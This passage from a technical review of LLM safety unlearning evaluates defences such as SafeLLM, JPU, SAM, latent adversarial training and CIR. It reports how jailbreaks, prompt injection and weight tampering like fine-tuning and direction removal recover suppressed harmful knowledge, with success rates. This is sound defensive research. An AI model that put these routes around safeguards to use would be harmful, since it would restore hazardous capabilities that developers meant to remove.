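Unlearning 100 harmful replies protected the models against most attacks that used other harmful requests, which they had never seen in training. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect and base it on more than 100 runs across two models and several methods. They explain it using the models' activations. Plain harmful requests have similar activations, but adding a jailbreak prompt shifts those activations, so a model that has learned to refuse the plain request may not recognise the disguised one. The activations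 of harmful replies, however, stay close together across subjects. These replies also share stock phrases and steps, so suppressing some of them suppresses others.

The effect was weaker on Mistral-7B, where PAIR still succeeded on 52% of held-out requests against RMU and 26% against Safe Unlearning. Many of the failures involved requests with no fixed answer, such as a persuasive article for a false claim, because there are too many ways to write one. Safe Unlearning also made Llama refuse 29.6% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 4.0% without the defence.

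Zhang and colleagues measure how thoroughly a model has unlearned by its perplexity on harmful replies. For Llama with Safe Unlearning, perplexity on the held-out replies rose from 1.71 to about 589,000, so the typical probability of each token fell from more than half to about one in 589,000. DPO with a small $\beta$ raised perplexity even further, to 855,000, and Zhang and colleagues count it as unlearning for that reason. High perplexity shows that a model is very unlikely to write those replies, but not that it has lost the knowledge behind them. Łucki and colleagues' DPO model, for example, regained most of its lost accuracy after brief fine-tuning.

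### Editing the layers behind a harmful word

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, look for the weights responsible for a harmful reply. Their method scores the reply for toxicity, finds the word that contributes most to the harm, and identifies the layers that do most to produce it. It then edits the feed-forward part of those layers, where researchers think models store much of their factual knowledge. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the edit $\Delta$ solves

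$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_s - V\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta K_c\rVert_F \le \kappa\,\lVert K_c\rVert_F$$

Here $K_s$ contains the layer's inputs when the model is about to write the harmful word, $V$ contains the outputs the edited layer should give for those inputs, and $K_c$ contains the layer's inputs on harmless text. The bound $\kappa$ limits how much the edit may disturb the processing of harmless text. Loosening it removes more harmful behaviour but reduces general ability.

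On Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, SafeLLM cut the success rate of jailbreaks on two held-out sets of questions from 79.7% to 6.2% and from 72.0% to 6.5%. Three older unlearning defences did almost as well, and on Llama-2-7B one of them, Safe Unlearning, slightly outperformed SafeLLM on one of the sets. The jailbreaks combined the test questions with 15 prompts that were written by hand or generated by GCG, PAIR and random search. A new search against the edited model might find more effective prompts.

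Li and colleagues describe the result as "targeted and irreversible forgetting". Their evidence is that the edited model also resisted reworded questions and further prompts of the same kinds. But the defence adds $\Delta$ to some weight matrices, so subtracting it would restore the original model exactly. An attacker who doesn't know $\Delta$ could try to undo its effect by fine-tuning, and showing that the forgetting is irreversible would require measuring how much fine-tuning that takes.

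### Jailbreaks that go around the unlearned parameters

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, first investigated why defences of this kind still fail. They took a model treated with Eraser, one of the older defences in the SafeLLM comparison, and identified the neurons that mattered most when it received a plain harmful request and those that mattered most when a jailbreak succeeded. In the middle layers, the two groups barely overlapped. The jailbreaks worked through parameters that unlearning had not changed. Closer to the output, the jailbreaks' activity increasingly followed the same path as plain harmful requests, and the model still produced the harmful reply.

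Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU) is a defence that keeps a changing pool of jailbreak prompts during training. In each round, it picks the prompts the current model fails to refuse and creates variants of them. It then traces the harmful reply backwards through the layers, selects the 0.05% of neurons most involved in jailbreaks but not in ordinary text, and trains those neurons towards refusal.

The tests covered one hand-written jailbreak, GCG, AutoDAN, changes to the settings that control how the model picks each next word, and a collection of 70,000 jailbreak prompts made by six methods. On Llama-2-7B, JPU lowered the success rate on the large collection from 21.2% to 4.4%. With a fixed pool of training prompts instead of a changing one, the rate was 7.9%. On Llama-3-8B, the full method only lowered it from 16.4% to 12.2%. The harmful questions in the collection came from the same set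 of 50 as JPU's training questions. Wang and colleagues treat the two as separate because the complete prompts differ, but the results may somewhat overstate JPU's effectiveness.

Changing how the model picks words goes a little beyond prompting but leaves the weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest adding parameter-level manipulation to the training pool in future work. Their diagnosis of Eraser gives reason to expect trouble from such manipulation, because a model that can produce harmful replies through untouched parameters must still have much of what it needs to produce them.

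### What training on prompts leaves open

A training set constrains a model's behaviour on its examples and on inputs the model processes similarly. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B only on refusals, the success rate of plain held-out requests fell from 67% to 34%, but GCG's success rate fell only from 87% to 84%. Unlearning harmful replies protects against many more prompts because the replies are more alike than the requests, but the protection still depends on a sample of replies. When they ran GCG on Llama with Safe Unlearning, using 240 questions from a broader benchmark, the defence did worse on subtle harms, such as biased judgements, and on requests that are harmful only in some contexts. These had little in common with the replies it had unlearned.

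Adding more sample prompts helps less against an optimiser, which keeps searching for inputs that work, including strings that no person would write. Zhang and colleagues ran GCG, which they call an adaptive attack because it refines its prompt against the model, but they did not adapt it to the defence. Doing so can make a large difference, as standard GCG also seemed to fail against RMU until Łucki and colleagues adapted it. Circuit breaking, which held GCG to 3% in the table above, failed completely against Schwinn's embedding attack. The low rates in the table may therefore depend partly on which search the researchers used.

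Changing the weights causes a different problem, because it can alter the mechanism that recognises a harmful request. Wang and colleagues write the aim of JPU as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}_p(\Phi(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_u(D_r)$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker's strategy for choosing prompts, $\Phi(x)$ the path that prompt $x$ takes through the model, $\mathcal{L}_p$ the penalty on harmful paths, and the last term preserves general ability. The attacker in this formula can choose any prompt but cannot touch the weights $\theta$. The defender therefore looks for weights that behave well as they stand. Nothing in the objective rewards weights that would still behave well after a small change, and there is no reason for training to find them by accident.

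An example from the ripple-effect study shows that the safeguard depends on the model recognising the request. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that Llama would begin its reply to one harmful request with the word "Here" fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. In a reply about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the same word fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. This selectivity keeps the model useful, but it also means that the model must still distinguish the two situations somewhere in its weights before it suppresses the word in one of them. An attacker who disables that distinction, or the response to it, doesn't need to disguise the request. Direction removal worked in a very similar way against RMU, and the questions the model could answer again were in plain English.

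Failed attacks also say less about the worst case than they seem to. Let $S(\theta, x)$ be the amount of harmful content that a model with weights $\theta$ gives in reply to prompt $x$, let $T$ be the set of prompts an evaluator has tried, and let $\delta$ be any change the attacker makes to the weights. Then

$$\max_{x \in T} S(\theta, x)\ \le\ \max_{x} S(\theta, x)\ \le\ \max_{x,\,\delta} S(\theta+\delta, x)$$

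Prompt testing measures the left-hand side. As Che and colleagues point out, this is a lower bound on the worst that any prompt can do, and trying more prompts can only raise it. An exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe.

If none of 100 randomly chosen prompts succeeds, the true success rate for prompts of that kind is probably below about 3%. This estimate doesn't help much against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random and needs only one that works.

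The right-hand side of the inequality is at least as large as the middle because the attacker can always leave the weights unchanged by setting $\delta$ to zero. No result about prompts puts an upper limit on the right-hand side.

### Rephrased questions in August 2026

Prompt testing has not settled whether unlearned models resist prompt attacks either. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then unlearned two of them with four methods: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers). A second language model rewrote the 40 questions about the two authors, trying again when an attempt failed. A third graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any grade above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

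The table gives the success rates. The rows for prompt injection and rephrasing are averages of the paper's figures. Prompt injection here means claiming some authority or imitating a system instruction. Forget Quality is a standard TOFU measure that approaches 1 when the unlearned model behaves like one never trained on data about the authors.

| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
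| Forget Quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Rephrasing | 66.3% | 68.1% | 67.5% | 79.4% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Prompt injection | 85.0% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| All prompts | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

Averaged over the four methods, the success rate was about 70% for rephrasing, 80% for both role-play and completion, and 87% for prompt injection. The model without unlearning scored 87.5% overall. On these figures, unlearning made little difference once someone reworded the question, even though SimNPO had a nearly perfect Forget Quality.

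The rates are probably too high.

Gupta and colleagues graded ten replies by hand, and their grades matched the automatic ones for seven. In two of the other three, the model had made up a wrong answer and the automatic grader counted it as a leak. Some correct answers were also easy to guess. Their main example of a leak is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. They give no success rate for a model that was not trained on these authors, which would have shown how much of the total came from lucky guesses and lenient grading. Computing Forget Quality already requires such a model, so the comparison should have been easy to add.

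Some of the leaks are genuine, however. One reply from the NPO model reproduced word for word a sentence about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his style, which no model could guess. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary prompts can still reach unlearned facts, but it does not reliably show how often they do.

Translating the questions into seven other languages, without any adversarial wording, produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. The low rate may partly reflect a different measure, which counts words shared with the reference answer. If the references were in English, a correct reply in Japanese or Arabic would score close to zero, and both languages scored exactly zero. The study was also small, using one three-billion-parameter model and facts it had learned in fine-tuning. It ran no gradient-based search, so an optimiser might have found more leaks.

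### How tampering relates to prompt attacks

Che and colleagues used the results of their 11 attacks on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B to examine whether tampering tests can reveal what prompt tests miss. For each model and attack, they recorded how many points of WMDP-Bio accuracy the attack restored. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attacks that account for most of the variation between models, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores.

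Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and varied equally, three components would have explained only about 27%. Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. The 89% figure may somewhat overstate how closely the attacks are related, because the analysis centred the data without putting the attacks on the same scale. Fine-tuning restored far more accuracy than the other attacks, so differences in how models responded to it probably account for much of the total variation. Consistent with this, the first component separates fine-tuning on biology texts from everything else.

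The five prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resists one of them will usually resist the rest. Resisting all five is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the later tests largely repeat the first. Tampering attacks correlated less with prompt attacks and with each other, so testing against them adds information.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, pruning, and attacks on embeddings or activations all restored more accuracy in the models that were more vulnerable to prompts. These attacks therefore help predict which models a new prompt attack will break. Fine-tuning on biology texts was less useful for ranking models but gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two such runs restored at least as much accuracy as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

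Che and colleagues also tested a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only the team members affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked, so it reasonably stood in for one that nobody had foreseen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Its success correlated less strongly with that of other attacks than before, although it still tracked the success of pruning and of fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

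These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of the 65 models are snapshots taken while training a single base model with eight methods, so they are far from 65 independent trials. Some of the fine-tuning also used the forget set, so it may have outperformed the prompt attacks partly by teaching the models the biology again.

### A stress test for closed models

Che and colleagues propose using tampering to test models with a margin of safety, much as engineers design a building to carry several times the expected load because they can't foresee every load it will meet. The developer of a closed model can change its weights, which users can't do, and so can test whether suppressed knowledge returns under more pressure than any user could apply. If it stays suppressed, there is less reason to worry that a prompt nobody has thought of will recover it.

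By the inequality above, the true worst case under tampering is an upper limit on the worst case under prompts, but no evaluator can compute it. A real test tries a handful of fine-tuning runs, and each could fall short of what some clever prompt achieves. Only experiments can show whether this happens, which is why the figures of 64 and 60 out of 65 matter.

Tampering also takes little compute. In Che and colleagues' implementation, GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model, while the fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16. The paper's appendix lists some fine-tuning runs of 50 steps, but that is still about a hundredth of GCG's minimum. A developer could easily run several fine-tuning attacks after every round of safety training.

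Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved forecasts of the best prompt attack's success. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, but Che and colleagues suspect it understates the benefit because their two most effective prompt attacks were very similar, so results from one already predicted the other well. A new kind of attack might resemble the known ones less. Tampering results did not improve forecasts of prompt attacks' average success.

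### Whether prompt robustness is the right target

A provider that keeps its weights secret and offers no fine-tuning can fairly object that tampering tests set a standard its product doesn't need to meet, because its users will only send prompts. Meeting that standard can also make the model worse. TAR, for example, resisted fine-tuning but made the model less fluent. A provider can also filter prompts, watch for suspicious accounts and fix a jailbreak once someone finds it, but these measures don't help once someone has downloaded the weights.

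The size of the safety margin also supports this objection. Fine-tuning restored the WMDP-Bio accuracy of a model protected by representation rerouting to 66%, but the best prompt attack reached only 28%. A provider that withheld the model because of the first figure might give up a useful product over an attack that none of its users could carry out. A tampering result that high is a reason to search harder for prompts that work, but it does not predict what the search will find.

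Still, the objection depends on the weights staying secret, and Che and colleagues list leaked models among the cases that tampering tests are meant to cover. A safeguard that works only against prompts gives no protection once someone has stolen the model. Many providers also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers tamper with the model in a limited way. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5, a closed model. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore needs more than robustness to prompts.

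Developers have sometimes tested models only with prompts, even when they planned to release the weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention tampering attacks, although anyone could download and fine-tune both models.

For a provider whose weights are secure and who sells no fine-tuning, the case for tampering tests rests entirely on how well they predict the success of prompt attacks. The evidence for that is narrower than the headline figures suggest. All of it comes from versions of one eight-billion-parameter model. When Che and colleagues switched to a different test of biology knowledge, from the UK AI Security Institute, most tampering attacks predicted little beyond what WMDP-Bio scores already did. They also repeated the experiment on nine models that had undergone refusal training or, in one case, training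 to comply. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of them, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

Those nine models were also tested against Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the testing company Haize Labs. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's success but did not generally exceed it. The tampered models had answered only single questions, so a provider could not treat those results as an upper limit on the success of attacks that use long conversations.

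## Unlearning hardened against small changes

Training a defence only against prompts does not train the model to stay safe after someone changes its weights. Some newer unlearning methods therefore perturb the model's weights or activations during training and favour forgetting that survives the perturbation. Other methods target parts of the activations that fine-tuning is slow to restore.

### Sharp and flat minima

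Unlearning lowers a forget loss, which is small when the model does badly on forget-set text. It stops near a minimum of that loss. Suppose two unlearned models have the forget losses

$$\ell_{\text{sharp}}(x) = \frac{100x^2}{2}, \qquad \ell_{\text{flat}}(x) = \frac{x^2}{2}$$

where $x$ is how far one weight has moved from the minimum. Both losses are zero at $x = 0$, so ordinary tests could not tell the two models apart. A shift of 0.1 raises the first loss by 100 × 0.01/2 = 0.5 and the second by only 0.005. A few steps of fine-tuning, or rounding to 4 bits, could therefore start to bring knowledge back in the first model while barely affecting the second.

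Reducing the curvature a hundredfold forces the attacker to move the weight only ten times as far. A loss with curvature $a$ rises by $L$ once the weight has moved by $\sqrt{2L/a}$, so the flat loss also reaches 0.5 when the weight has moved by 1. The attacker can usually cover the extra distance by training for longer.

A flat minimum can make suppression last longer without removing the knowledge. Shankar and colleagues distinguish between suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting. They consider true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and conclude that none of the methods they review reliably achieves it.

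The distance between the unlearned weights and the original ones may matter as much as curvature. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set as a reference. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%. The paper's remedy is weight-space regularisation, which adds a term to the unlearning loss that depends on the weights themselves, for example by rewarding distance from the original model. It is uncertain how well this carries over to language models, where moving far from the original weights can easily damage everything else the model has learned.

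### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalise to new data. Instead of the forget loss at the current weights $\theta$, the developer minimises the worst forget loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

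$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights, $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are the forget and retain losses, and $\lambda$ scales the retain loss. The forget loss can come from an existing method such as NPO.

Suppose training could end at the sharp minimum above or at a flat one where the forgetting is slightly worse, with a loss of 0.1 at the bottom. The sharp minimum scores better under ordinary unlearning because its loss is zero. With $\rho$ = 0.1, the worst nearby losses are 0.5 for the sharp minimum and 0.105 for the flat one, so the flat one scores better under sharpness-aware unlearning.

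Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would require a search at every update. SAM instead treats the loss as a straight line over short distances:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + g^{\top}\delta, \qquad g = \nabla\ell_f(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\delta$ points along $g$ and has the full length $\rho$, which gives

$$\delta^{*} = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad \ell_f(\theta+\delta^{*}) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

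The approximate objective therefore penalises a steep slope as well as a high loss. Each update takes two steps:

1. Compute $g$ and move the weights temporarily to $\theta + \delta^{*}$.
2. Compute the forget gradient there, return to $\theta$, and take a normal training step using that gradient plus $\lambda$ times the retain gradient at $\theta$.

The additional gradient roughly doubles the training time. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning with SAM took 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as with Adam, the usual optimiser. One run took 31 minutes instead of 15. SAM should still need much less computation than TAR, whose simulated attacks require many gradients for each update. But SAM accounts for only one small step, whereas a real attacker takes many and recalculates the direction each time.

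Fan and colleagues report that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently made models more resistant to relearning from a small number of forget-set examples, on both WMDP and MUSE. The models also resisted jailbreaks better, although the objective contains no prompts. One possible reason is that changing the input to a layer can have the same effect as changing its weights. If a layer computes $W\mathbf{x}$, moving the input by $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ gives the same output as adding

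$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\Delta\mathbf{x}\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

to the weights. Robustness to small weight changes should therefore bring some robustness to small input changes. The match holds for only one token at a time, though, and a jailbreak may shift the activations much further than $\rho$ allows for.

Later results from Lang and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind the SAM defence, are less favourable to it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on part of the forget set for 100 steps. For a seven-billion-parameter model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels with NPO, this raised the score on questions about the novels from 0 to 34.8 without SAM and from 0 to 22.5 with it. But SAM had also lowered the score for related knowledge the model was meant to keep, from 53.7 to 35.2.

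On the BBC news half of the benchmark, ordinary unlearning with NPO lowered the model's score on the forgotten articles only from 64.0 to 48.2, so there was little forgetting to protect. After the attack, that model scored 50.0 and the SAM version scored 47.6. With gradient difference as the unlearning method, the SAM version scored higher after the attack than the ordinary one, 51.3 against 48.2. These results suggest that SAM's benefit depends heavily on the data and the unlearning method, and that some of it may come from damage to neighbouring knowledge.

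*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* compares SAM with plain gradient descent and describes the trade-off more favourably. SAM normally helps a model generalise by discouraging it from memorising noise, but it loses this property when the model is fitting the forget set. According to the analysis, SAM can maintain performance with a weaker signal from the retain set, which lets the developer put more weight on forgetting. That claim is hard to reconcile with the drop from 53.7 to 35.2, unless the retain weight was badly tuned for SAM in that experiment.

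### Changing only the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Lang and colleagues found that cruder optimisers than Adam can make unlearning more durable even if the loss stays the same. Two of them, signSGD and signAdam, keep only the sign of each entry in the update and discard its size. A zeroth-order optimiser doesn't compute gradients at all. It moves the weights a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $\mathbf{u}_i$, then the same distance the other way, and estimates the slope from the two losses:

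$$\hat{\nabla}f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu\mathbf{u}_i)-f(\theta-\mu\mathbf{u}_i)}{2\mu}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

The average of this estimate is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of a smoothed loss, $f_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}}[f(\theta+\mu\mathbf{u})]$. With $\mu$ = 0.1, the smoothed loss at the minimum is again 0.5 for the sharp one-weight loss above and 0.005 for the flat one. A zeroth-order optimiser should therefore also favour flat minima.

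This argument weakens as the number of weights grows. For example, in a model with 1,000 weights, where the loss has curvature 100 along one weight and 1 along each of the others, the worst shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. A random shift of that length raises it by only about 0.0055 on average, because it rarely lines up with the steep direction. If unlearning is fragile in only a few directions, smoothing would mostly miss them and may not fully explain the results.

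Zeroth-order updates are noisy and make the model forget less thoroughly, so Lang and colleagues also built a hybrid that alternates between Adam and zeroth-order steps and ends with zeroth-order steps. The table shows their results for NPO on the Harry Potter novels. Recall measures overlap with the real text, and the last column gives the average score on three general tests, calculated from the paper's scores.

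| Optimiser | Recall at 4 bits | Forgotten knowledge after relearning | Related knowledge before relearning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.3 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 36.2 |
| Adam | 48.5 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 27.2 |
| signSGD | 15.6 | 20.6 | 44.5 | 29.9 |
| signAdam | 30.7 | 25.8 | 35.9 | 28.5 |
| SAM | 30.0 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 26.7 |
| Zeroth-order | 16.2 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Hybrid | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 25.2 |

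The attack itself damages models, cutting the score of the one that had never unlearned anything from 59.4 to 36.8. If 36.8 is taken as the most any model could score after this attack, the Adam model recovered about 95% of it. The zeroth-order model still scored 23.9 on the forgotten novels before the attack and 16.4 after it, so its low final score partly reflects damage from the attack.

The hybrid's two zeros suggest that unlearning left the model unable to handle this kind of text normally. A model that has never read the novels should learn at least something about them from 100 steps of training on them. Even without that training, the model that MUSE's developers retrained without the novels scores about 14 for recall, because some phrases are easy to guess. The hybrid also scored 28.4 and 23.5 on two general tests with four options per question, close to the 25 expected from guessing.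 The Adam model did only slightly better, so NPO itself caused much of the damage.

On the news articles, the hybrid protected the model less completely. With gradient difference, relearning raised the hybrid model's score on the forgotten articles from 25.7 to 40.0, while the Adam model reached 48.2. Before the attack, the hybrid model scored 29.2 on the articles it should have kept, and the Adam model scored 46.0.

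Lang and colleagues also tested the unlearning of hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B, attacking it by fine-tuning on 40 forget-set examples for different numbers of passes. For both RMU and NPO, the hybrid resisted relearning better than Adam or SAM, though the pure zeroth-order optimiser resisted it best in the longest attacks. The original model averaged 53.3 on the general tests. After RMU, the average was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with zeroth-order steps alone, so the added resistance came with a loss of general ability here.

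The optimiser may not be the only reason for the added robustness. Lang and colleagues searched over learning rates up to five times higher for the zeroth-order and hybrid runs, and gave those runs more steps (400 instead of 150 on WMDP). Zhang and colleagues had already found that a higher learning rate helps unlearning survive quantisation, because the edits are larger. Some separate evidence suggests that the optimiser does matter. When Lang and colleagues averaged the weights of Adam and signAdam models in various proportions, performance stayed stable, which suggests that both had settled in the same basin. When they averaged Adam and zeroth-order models, it did not, so those models had probably settled in different basins. A fairer test would match the total distance that each optimiser moves the weights.

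### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training uses the same min-max form as SAM but perturbs activations instead of weights. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at some middle layer and $m_\theta$ for the layers above it. In simplified form, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell_f\big(m_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

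The perturbation $\delta$ can differ for every text, whereas SAM applies one shift of the weights to all of them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, in which $\delta$ is chosen to bring out a particular unwanted output, such as a hazardous answer. Its developers added the method to existing techniques for unlearning, resisting jailbreaks and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They argue that activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, and report that the defence can generalise to ways of eliciting knowledge that were not used in training. They had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning to keep the training stable.

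This objective covers direction removal fairly directly. Deleting the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{r}$ moves the activations by $|\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}|$, so if $\epsilon$ is at least that large, the inner maximisation includes the attack at that layer. Fine-tuning is harder to cover because it changes many layers at once and can alter how the model processes a perturbation.

In Che and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, latent adversarial training made RMU slightly more fluent but no harder to undo. The best tampering attack recovered 84% of the lost accuracy with this training and 70% without it.

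### Forgetting that survives unrelated fine-tuning

Customers can undo unlearning by accident, simply by fine-tuning a model for their own purposes. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses this with invariant risk minimisation, a technique for learning relationships that hold in several settings at once. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them, for instance, fails on a beach, and the technique looks for features that work in both places. Its usual practical form adds a penalty to the loss:

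$$\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \gamma\sum_{i}\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell_i(w,\theta)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss in setting $i$, $w$ is a small part of the model, such as a scaling factor on its output, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero when adjusting $w$ would no longer reduce the loss in any setting. For unlearning, the settings are fine-tuning tasks, and the hope is that fine-tuning on them will do less to disrupt whatever keeps the knowledge suppressed.

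Using a single unrelated fine-tuning dataset made the unlearned models more resilient to fine-tuning on new tasks. On WMDP, the method improved robustness by an average of 23% over RMU across six fine-tuning tasks, without reducing accuracy on those tasks. This is useful for a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model, but less reassuring against an attacker, who won't choose an unrelated task when fine-tuning on ten general biology texts is enough to undo RMU.

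### Editing what relearning is slow to restore

Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise, rather than pushing them towards a single vector as RMU does. This leaves less of a common shift for an attacker to remove. In Che and colleagues' comparison, it resisted prompts well and reduced fluency only slightly, but short fine-tuning runs still recovered 88% of the lost accuracy.

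Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at which parts of the activations change during unlearning and which change back during relearning. They collected Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and computed their principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

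Their theory treats the model as approximately linear. If the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, then after $T$ steps of relearning the reversed share of the change is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. Ten steps reverse 99% of the change along the dominant component and 5% along the minor one. After 1,000 steps, the minor component is also at 99%. On this formula, editing minor components delays an attacker by a factor of 100 but doesn't stop them. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that relearning gradients along minor components average out across many examples, so that even unlimited training could not reliably rebuild them. That would be much stronger protection, but no attack of finite length can confirm it.

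Minor component unlearning applies this idea by projecting the mean and the dominant components out of the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Attackers use the same operation for direction removal. Xiao and colleagues combined minor component unlearning with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that trains the feed-forward layers to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones.

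They also combined it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang developed in 2025. CIR removes the dominant components from the gradient instead of from the loss. To see why this might help, take a layer that computes $W\mathbf{a}$. A training step of size $\eta$ on one input $\mathbf{a}$ changes the layer's output for another input $\mathbf{a}'$ by

$$-\eta\,\mathbf{s}\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}')$$

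where $\mathbf{s}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If all texts share a large common component, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}'$ is large for almost any pair. Unlearning virology then disturbs the processing of everything else, and fine-tuning on other text can undo the change through the same shared component. Removing that component from the unlearning step should reduce both problems.

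Xiao and colleagues followed Deeb and Roger's attack design. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the other 20%. The table shows their results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with recovered shares calculated from the accuracies reported in the paper.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% | – | – |
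| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU, minor components | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU, CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| RMU, both | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking, both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

The best combination held accuracy to 31.6% after the attack, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But targeting minor components did little by itself, lowering accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP Breaking. For MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding minor-component targeting lowered accuracy by another 5.6 points. The recovered shares overstate this last step, because the CIR version started at 20.2%, below chance, and so had more room to rise.

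The low MMLU scores for plain RMU also suggest it was a weak baseline. It lowered MMLU by 12 points here, but by only one point in Łucki and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr-7B. On the biology questions, the original model scored 64.0%. After relearning, plain RMU scored 49.8%, RMU with minor components 48.7% and RMU with CIR 47.6%, so either addition alone made unlearning only slightly more resistant to relearning. CIR preserved general knowledge much better in the biology experiment, with an MMLU score of 63.7% against 45.5% for plain RMU.

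Attacks other than relearning also matter. The RMU version of the new loss keeps RMU's fixed target vector, so it may still be vulnerable to direction removal.

### Making toxic and harmless text indistinguishable

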